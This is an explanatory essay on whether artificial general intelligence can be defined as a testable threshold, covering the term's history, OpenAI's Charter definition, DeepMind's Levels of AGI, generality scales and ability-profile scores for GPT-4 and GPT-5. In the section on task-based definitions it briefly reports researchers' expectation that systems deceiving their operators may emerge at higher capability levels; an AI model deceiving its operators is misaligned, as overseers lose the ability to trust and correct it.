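# Artificial general intelligence as a threshold: how it is defined, whether it can be tested, and which risks do not depend on it

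## Where the term came from and what a threshold requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of mental tasks. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. Some researchers denied it. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither executive had named a definition or a test.

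### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system does one kind of work. A program that translates, predicts the shapes of proteins or plays chess may do its job superbly but be unable to do another. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, distinguishes general systems by transfer, meaning that they learn new skills efficiently, reason about unfamiliar situations, and carry knowledge from one setting to another without retraining for each task.

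Breadth is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely coherent, yet they would attempt almost any request. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) uses this contrast to treat generality and skill level as two dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares mostly about generality. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here because the models of that time did things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Someone who requires both breadth and expert skill could accept all the same facts about those models and still conclude that they were not AGI.

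### From Turing's game to a book title

In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing judged the question of whether machines can think too unclear to argue over and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when one player was a machine as when both were people. The game's great merit is that anyone can run it without first agreeing on what thinking is. But a machine can win without persuading people who never accepted the game as a stand-in for thinking. The AGI Society's table of proposed tests lists evidence from earlier GPT models under Turing's game, and people still argue over AGI.

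Early AI researchers wanted to build machines with broad abilities. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that computers would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. By the late 1990s much of the field had turned to single problems, and its best-known success was Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who wanted to return to the original goal.

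The earliest known use of the phrase is in a paper Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) argued that self-replicating molecular factories and advanced AI could each upset the military balance between great powers. Gubrud defined the AI he feared as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

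Gubrud started with a consequence, a war machine that runs itself "without delay or resistance", and worked back to the kind of system that would produce it. He wrote that AI systems would probably develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". He also wrote that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a machine does not tire, has direct access to databases and fast calculation, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling.

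The people who made the phrase common arrived at it separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel (2011) recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he preferred it to the alternatives. He objected to "strong AI" because it implied that everybody else's systems were weak and because it already named a philosophical thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

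The name also echoed "general intelligence" in psychology, the *g* factor. People who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying trait. Others dispute that idea. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. She noted that young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners, so one mental ability can come at the expense of another. Goertzel himself conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others.

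His book with Pennachin (published in 2005 by his account, in 2007 according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World) defined AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system that has a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was created. The definition doesn't mention humans or include any numbers. It was specific enough to name a research programme, since the two editors wanted to distinguish their aim from what they called "run-of-the-mill" AI research. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, took the label as an insult to everyone else. She notes that many of the supposedly narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

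Since then the meaning has changed. Older conceptions included physical work. One test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs while computers improved rapidly at mathematics, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. According to Mitchell, common definitions then dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. More recently, many people have used the term for something well above human ability. Goertzel, who always expected machines to surpass human level, told Musser that this level is "an arbitrary point".

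### Three conditions for a threshold

A threshold needs a more precise definition than a research aim does, because a system is either below it or above it, and people expect something to follow when a system crosses it. A well-defined threshold is determinate, meaning that its definition determines which side each system falls on; testable, meaning that someone can find out which side a system is on by examining it; and significant, meaning that crossing it changes something that matters.

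The boiling point of water does well on all three. At sea-level pressure the line is at about 100 °C, a thermometer shows whether water has reached it, and crossing it matters to cooks and steam engineers because the liquid turns to vapour. But the figure is incomplete without the pressure, since water boils at around 70 °C near the top of Everest. A definition of AGI is similarly incomplete if it leaves out which humans, which tasks or which tools it means, and how someone fills in those details may decide whether a system qualifies.

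Legal adulthood has a precise threshold because legislators set one, in many countries at the eighteenth birthday. A court can apply it by checking a birth certificate, without any theory of maturity. If there is no certificate, X-rays of teeth and wrist bones give only a range of likely ages, so a doctor may be unable to tell whether a seventeen-year-old is under eighteen. Unlike boiling, turning eighteen involves no sudden physical change, in the brain or elsewhere. The birthday matters because the law attaches votes and contracts to it. A threshold for AGI could also matter by agreement, even if it matched no sudden change inside any machine. Some government policies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell points out that the choice of definition could change how those policies apply.

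Baldness fails as a threshold because it is not determinate. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but no single hair makes the difference, and counting more carefully would not change that. Philosophers call such terms vague. Setting the line at a number, say 10,000 hairs, would make it determinate and testable but no longer significant, because nobody cares about the difference between 9,999 hairs and 10,001. "Bald" is still a useful word, and the clear cases differ in ways that people do care about. Defenders of the AGI concept can say the same of their term. Brockman came close to this when he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The defence works for a word used in conversation, but less well for a rule that has to take effect on a particular day.

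A threshold can also be determinate but impossible to test. Napoleon either had more than 100,000 hairs on the morning of Waterloo or he did not, and nobody will ever find out which. A definition of AGI that requires "real understanding" risks the same problem, since there may be a true answer for each machine but no agreed way to find it.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *capability* is what a system can do when it has a task and suitable tools. Testers infer it from performance, usually on a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' 2025 article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares benchmarks to student exams. In it, David Rein of the testing organisation METR warns that the benchmark results companies publish give little information about what models can do in the real world, though they are reasonably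 informative for comparing one model with another.

A model takes such an exam through a *harness*, the software that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. Changing the harness can change the score dramatically. In ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that let it retain its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* stresses that the model itself was the same in both runs. Whether Astra can master these games therefore depends on the harness, just as the temperature at which water boils depends on air pressure.

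The *comparison group* is the humans who set the standard, such as the median adult or the top tenth of a profession. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than its median human baseline on 96% of levels. If the baseline were instead the most efficient human on each level, that share would be the same or lower, even though Astra's performance was unchanged.

Finally, a system has an *uneven ability profile*, which researchers often call jaggedness, when it is far above human level at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. A standard but dated example is a chatbot that answers doctoral-level science questions and then miscounts the letter *r* in "strawberry". Newer systems have gaps elsewhere. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model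 can automate a workflow of several steps. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, so these scores are only weak evidence of unevenness. A proper comparison would need human scores on both tests.

Because AI systems have uneven abilities, a definition of AGI must also specify what counts as one system before anyone can judge whether it qualifies. Otherwise, people may add together the strengths of different systems. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society objects to counting such a result towards Astra's generality, since abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any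 one of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions did not matter much while AGI was still very far off, but that the details become relevant as we get closer. This raises two questions. The first is whether any definition of AGI meets all three conditions, so that a competent examiner could tell whether a machine has crossed the threshold and explain why that matters. The second is which decisions about risk depend on that finding, rather than on whether a machine can do some particular dangerous thing.

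## Definitions based on tasks and paid work

Many definitions of AGI compare machines with people task by task, and the best-known of them counts only work that has economic value. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Charter, OpenAI did not define these terms or appoint anyone to decide when a system meets the definition.

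OpenAI has also used other wordings. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "automated systems", a weaker requirement than high autonomy, since a dishwasher is automated but not highly autonomous. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Altman (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI.

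The wording matters because OpenAI commits in the Charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Estimating that chance requires knowing what would count as success.

### The Charter's definition word by word

Any such definition has to choose which humans, tasks and tools it refers to, and the Charter leaves these choices open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) counts effort as another of these choices.

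Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, so a system without a robot body would have to make up for all of them with other kinds of work. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Excluding it makes the definition much easier to meet. Unpaid work is also difficult to classify, since a nanny earns a wage for looking after a child and a parent does not, though the work is much the same. Morris and colleagues also doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence. Emotional intelligence has no price of its own, even if it helps someone succeed as a chief executive.

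The *humans* could be average adults, average practitioners or the best practitioners. An average adult cannot fly an airliner or fit a boiler, so beating average adults at most jobs would be fairly easy. The typical practitioner is a more natural standard because employers hire practitioners. The comparison also depends on which tools that person may use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which it would be of little use to compare with a motorist who has no modern safety aids, because the car would replace a motorist who has them. By the same reasoning, an AI that does accounting should be compared with an accountant who already uses earlier AI tools.

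To *outperform* someone may mean doing better work, or doing it faster or more cheaply. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Suppose a clerk needs an hour for each task but almost never fails. The clerk is the better choice for running a payroll, but Astra may be better for a rough draft that someone will check anyway.

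That checking matters to whether a system counts as *highly autonomous*. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a five-step scale of autonomy. At the middle step, a system does most tasks independently but still needs a person's input for critical decisions. At the next step up, it does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and people oversee it in others. Readers of the Charter might disagree about whether a system that drafts excellent contracts for a lawyer to approve is autonomous enough. Finally, the plural *systems* seems to allow a collection of specialised programs to qualify together, even if none of them is general.

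### What "most" means

Once all of that is settled, someone still has to decide how to count. Suppose a law office has six tasks and everyone agrees who does each one better.

| Task | Hours per week | Hourly pay | Weekly pay | Better performer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sorting post | 5 | $20 | $100 | AI system |
| Booking appointments | 5 | $20 | $100 | AI system |
| Transcribing interviews | 10 | $20 | $200 | AI system |
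| Drafting standard contracts | 10 | $40 | $400 | AI system |
| Negotiating settlements | 10 | $100 | $1,000 | Human |
| Arguing in court | 10 | $120 | $1,200 | Human |

The AI system outperforms humans at four of the six tasks (67%), which is most of the work if each task counts equally. Those four tasks also take up most of the hours, 30 out of 50. But they account for only $800 of the $3,000 that the office pays each week (27%), so the system falls well short of outperforming humans at most of the work when tasks are weighted by pay.

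Another problem with counting tasks is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the office manager splits negotiation into three tasks and court work into three more, and the humans are better at all six, the system's share drops to four out of ten even though the system hasn't changed. Weighting tasks by pay avoids this because total wages stay the same however the work is divided.

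Measuring by pay has its own problem because automation can change what tasks pay. Once a cheap system does the first four tasks, their price will probably fall. If it falls by nine-tenths, they are worth $80 a week out of a new total of $2,280, and the system's share drops from 27% to under 4%. A system could therefore move further from the threshold even as it improved. To prevent that, the definition would have to fix the wages and the list of jobs as of some date, and the Charter gives no date for either.

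### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions, including the Charter's, and drew up six principles for a better one.

1. Judge a system by its capabilities and not by the processes inside it. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. Measure both generality and performance, since breadth alone is not enough.
3. Test cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities add to a system's generality, but AGI does not require them.
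4. Look at potential, not deployment. A system that can do the tasks qualifies even if nobody has put it to work.
5. Choose realistic tasks that people value, even when these are harder to score automatically.
6. Describe the path to AGI in stages instead of defining a single endpoint.

The resulting scheme has two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard, and the scheme divides it into only two categories, narrow and general.

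| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
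| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

A general system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to earn that level. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI overall, because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level in mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks.

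That rating is now out of date. At the least, a model such as Astra no longer has the weakness in mathematics, though high marks in mathematics alone would not show which level Astra is on. In a 2025 revision, the team renamed Level 4, which had been "Virtuoso", and kept the 2023 examples. Three of its members, including Morris and Shane Legg, then contributed to a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which rates three hypothetical systems and no real ones.

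The follow-up also changes the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. If one in twenty people in such a sample can program, a model that beats only the weakest tenth of programmers would be at the 10th percentile of skilled adults but the 95th percentile of the sample. The gap would be smaller for the broad abilities that Burnell and colleagues mainly want to test, such as memory and attention, because everyone has those to some degree.

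Comparing each task with skilled people also means that no individual human would count as Competent if the list of tasks contains many specialist skills. This is odd because Competent is the level that sounds most like ordinary human ability. A typical French accountant, for example, may reach the median in French and in accounting, but not in radiology, Finnish or organic chemistry.

Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI on the standard levels of driving automation, which let engineers and policymakers say exactly how much of the driving a car does. They wanted each level to have its own tests, risks and suitable ways of working with people, so that policymakers would not think only about an extreme final stage. The levels can also accommodate rival definitions. In the team's scheme, the Emerging level covers Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, and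 the Competent level covers Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The team places the Charter's definition at the Exceptional level without giving a reason. If "outperform humans" means outperforming the typical practitioner, Competent would be closer.

So the scheme helps show that people who disagree about AGI may be referring to different rows of the table. But it has five levels, and the threshold for each needs a precise standard. Morris and colleagues did not propose a set of tasks. They expected the proportion a system must pass to be very high but below 100%, and they declined to give a figure, which leaves "most" as undefined here as it is in the Charter.

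### Generality by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept much of this scheme but object to its treatment of generality. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how general it is. They replace the two columns, narrow and general, with a scale. A null value below the scale, G.0, describes something that can perform no task in any domain.

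- G.1: the agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a group of related tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that call on different mental abilities.
- G.4: it does so in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

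They place AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. The objection is good, and it fits Morris and colleagues' own description of generality as a range of tasks, since a range can be wider or narrower. However, the new scale doesn't settle whether AGI begins at G.4, G.5 or some other level. Checking whether a system has reached G.4 also means counting domains, which is no easier than counting the tasks in the law office.

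The scale is also coarse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools for operating a computer, gets the same generality rating as the much older chatbot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it higher on three other scales: autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and efficacy, meaning its ability to affect its surroundings. The Waymo car is less general than either chatbot but scores higher than both of them on autonomy and efficacy, because it drives itself through real traffic. A system can therefore become able to change more in the world without becoming more general.

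### Potential and deployment

The main dispute about these definitions is whether a system must actually do the work or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues object that the Charter's wording seems to require deployment, because a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it. A machine might never do a job it is able to do because a law forbids it, customers dislike it or its developer considers it unsafe. A definition that requires deployment would also identify such machines too late for a government that wants to prepare before they are widely used.

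Critics reply that a laboratory cannot establish that a system outperforms people at a job. Test tasks are already written down, with the necessary documents attached and a way to mark the answer. Much of a job consists of working out what needs doing, noticing that an instruction is mistaken, and dealing with the results for months. A test could have an AI system negotiate a settlement against an actor, but it would be much harder to test whether a real client would trust the system or whether the settlement would still look wise two years later. Aguilera Briones concludes that economic definitions remain indeterminate without evidence that machines have substituted for labour. That conclusion comes from one person's scoring of several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has independently repeated the scoring.

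GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations and is the closest thing the company has to a test of the Charter's definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article, reports that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and the system card for Astra. It adds that even a high score would not prove AGI, because GDPval tests one-shot tasks rather than whole jobs held over months. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. That figure is Astra's success rate, and OpenAI would also need results from competent office workers on the same tasks to show that Astra outperforms humans.

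Researchers who would judge systems by their potential accept that performance in use can differ from it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better pictures than most people can. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since ordinary users struggled to write instructions that brought out its best work, so they wanted tests to approximate performance in use. Burnell and colleagues regard tests of mental abilities as no substitute for trying a system on the actual workflow, and they say researchers have yet to establish how the abilities on their list relate to performance in real work.

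But deployment can understate or overstate a system's ability. A hospital may reject an excellent diagnostic system because it fears lawsuits, and a shop may replace its staff with a bad chatbot because the chatbot is cheap. Adoption depends on price, law and habit as well as ability, and it can take a long time to spread through the economy. If critics demanded widespread replacement of workers as proof, they would be measuring all of these factors together.

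A field trial avoids the worst of both problems. An employer could give a system and a group of experienced workers the same job for six months, with real clients and the same tools, and have assessors compare the results without knowing who produced them. This would test the system's potential under working conditions without requiring the rest of the economy to adopt it. Morris and colleagues are therefore right that a definition should refer to potential, though their critics are right that short laboratory tests are weak evidence of it. Because the Charter's definition refers to *most* work, researchers would need trials across a large share of occupations, and developers might well replace the model before the trials finished.

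### Whether these definitions mark a threshold

As written, neither the Charter's definition nor the Levels scheme sets an exact threshold. Someone could make the Charter's definition far more precise by choosing a cutoff, much as legislators set the age of adulthood. For example, a system might qualify if, with nobody checking its work, it beats a median practitioner who has ordinary software but no AI at tasks that earned more than half of all wages in 2025. That version could in principle be tested, at great expense. But someone else could include physical work, allow the practitioner an AI assistant, or count tasks instead of wages, and each choice could move the date of AGI by years.

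These definitions do better on significance, at least for clear cases. A machine that could do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people would threaten most people's main source of income, whether or not it was called AGI. The exact threshold matters much less, because little would change on the day the share of paid work a system could do, measured by wages, rose from 49% to 51%.

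Morris and colleagues link Expert AGI to mass job losses, and they think extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators, are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. They also warn that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter for safety, and that strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Because a system has to meet a level's standard on only most tasks, two systems could both be Competent AGI even if one was expert at chemistry and the other hopeless at it. A regulator worried about chemical weapons would need to treat them very differently, but could not tell them apart by their level alone.

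## Definitions based on a profile of human mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists have long used to profile people's mental abilities. Ten groups of tests give a total between 0% and 100%, and 100% means AGI. A regulator who wants to know whether a system is expert or hopeless at chemistry needs separate scores for separate abilities.

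The 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about current AI. They leave economic value out of their definition because the iPhone can earn billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They also leave out physical skills because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its limbs or sensors.

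### How psychologists derived the abilities

The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human abilities on three levels. General intelligence, the *g* factor, is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze quickly, are at the bottom.

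Psychologists worked out this arrangement from correlations between test scores. A correlation of 1 means that people's scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. Suppose a thousand adults take tests of vocabulary, history, mental rotation and paper folding. Vocabulary and history correlate at 0.7, as do rotation and folding, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. The two high correlations suggest two broad abilities, one verbal and one spatial. Because the low correlations are still above zero, all four tests also seem to have something in common.

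Factor analysis quantifies this by treating each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, with weights chosen to reproduce the correlations. In this invented example, a general factor could account for 30% of the variation in each test, and a verbal or spatial factor for another 40%. A verbal and a spatial test would share only the general factor and have a correlation of 0.3, while two verbal tests would also share the verbal factor and have a correlation of 0.7. The remaining 30% of the variation would be due to chance or specific to one test.

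According to Hendrycks and colleagues, CHC theory draws on more than a century of such analyses, and almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow it to some extent. They call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence but also refer readers to psychologists who dispute it.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points.

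| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
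| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper scored GPT-5 at 58%. Its summary listed 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores for that ability added up to 4.

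GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories because it could not keep learning from experience after its training ended. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a kind of amnesia in which each session starts afresh. On retrieval, a separate ability that concerns what a model learned in training, GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

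GPT-5 lost points under several headings because of poor vision. It lost 6 points for visual processing and got only 1 of the 4 points for visual working memory and 2 of the 4 for induction, which means working out a rule from examples. Khoja, who is one of the 33 authors, and Hiscott suspect that GPT-5 did poorly on induction mostly because it had trouble seeing the puzzles. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture. Slow handling of images also lowered GPT-5's speed score. The ten ability scores are therefore not independent, and a single improvement in vision could raise four of them.

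Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary research and engineering can close every gap except memory storage, which they expect to need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Their evidence is better for some gaps than for others. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models barely beat guessing. For that gap, they rely on a general expectation that better models improve at most things. Khoja estimated a one in two chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. In a later note on the article, he said newer models had made him more confident.

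In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so there was no official score for Astra or any other 2026 model. Astra's strength in mathematics would not lift its total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks there. Outsiders could score these models themselves, since the paper describes tasks that anyone can set and mark by hand. However, two markers might disagree, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people will have to judge whether a marker was reasonable.

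### Turning ten scores into one

The 57% score gives every ability the same weight. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. If someone who thinks memory matters most gave 25% each to long-term storage and retrieval, and 6.25% to each of the other eight abilities, GPT-5 would score 43%. Storage would contribute nothing, retrieval 10 points and the other eight about 33. If the 25% weights went to mathematics and to reading and writing instead, GPT-5 would score 73%.

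A plain average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues say its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits poorly with a score that adds the parts together. They address this by publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

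A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more heavily. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore both score 0%, and this method shows none of the progress between them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise by averaging over a whole family of averages. With each score *s* written as a fraction of full marks, the family is

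$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. For two scores of 90% and 10%, these three averages are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati's coherence score is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

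$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$$

Fourati used the earlier scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%.

| Value of *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (plain average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence score** | **7%** | **24%** |

The coherence score replaces a choice of weights with other choices that are harder to notice. One is how to treat zeros. Fourati replaces any zero with a millionth of full marks to stop the calculation collapsing, which is why GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% here and not zero. With a thousandth of full marks, it would be about 31%. Another choice is the range of *p* to average over. GPT-5's curve is almost flat at zero for most of the negative half, so averaging from 0 to 1 would give a coherence score of about 46%, while averaging from −2 to 1 would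 give about 16%.

The coherence score responds strongly to GPT-5's worst weakness. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its plain average would rise by only 3 points, to 61%, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. Whether the larger increase fairly represents the improvement depends on how many tasks the missing memory had impaired, which the formula does not measure.

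Fourati offers some outside support for GPT-5's 24% score by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on that test, both closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because making the test easier or harder would change the percentages without any change in GPT-5.

Treating every ability as essential also causes a problem. If a deaf professor scored zero for auditory processing, a geometric mean would put her general intelligence at zero, however well she did on the other nine abilities. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. When Fourati applies the same method to the separate skills within each ability, GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero. It falls because GPT-5 could not keep a beat, judge a tune or pick out the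 sounds within words, even though it had full marks for transcribing speech.

These disputes affect how far a system seems to be from AGI, but they don't affect the threshold, because a system with full marks for all ten abilities scores 100% with any weights and any of these averages. The choice of weights and average matters if someone accepts a score below 100% as AGI. With a plain average, for instance, a system could score 95% with only half marks for memory.

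### Human abilities as a description of machines

CHC theory explains how people differ, so it may overlook abilities that nearly everyone has. All the runners in a race have legs, so legs explain none of the differences in their times, even though nobody could run without them. Similarly, knowing that a cup stays on the table when you look away may add little to the correlations between adults' test scores, but a machine might lack that knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues cover some of these abilities with questions about common sense and videos of implausible events, but they can't be sure they have covered them all.

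The correlations also allow psychologists to infer a lot from a short test. A person who is good at remembering words will usually be fairly good at remembering sounds. But GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and none with sound, so testing it only with text would have been badly misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many narrow abilities directly. They also cite studies in which AI systems' abilities correlated strongly with the computing power used to train them. This suggests that larger models tend to be better at many things, but it doesn't show that machine abilities fall into the ten human groups.

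The best reply is that the definition is only about whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, so a list of human abilities is a sensible checklist however the machine works inside. Burnell and colleagues similarly judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how. They expect that some human abilities will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have some abilities with no human counterpart. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it.

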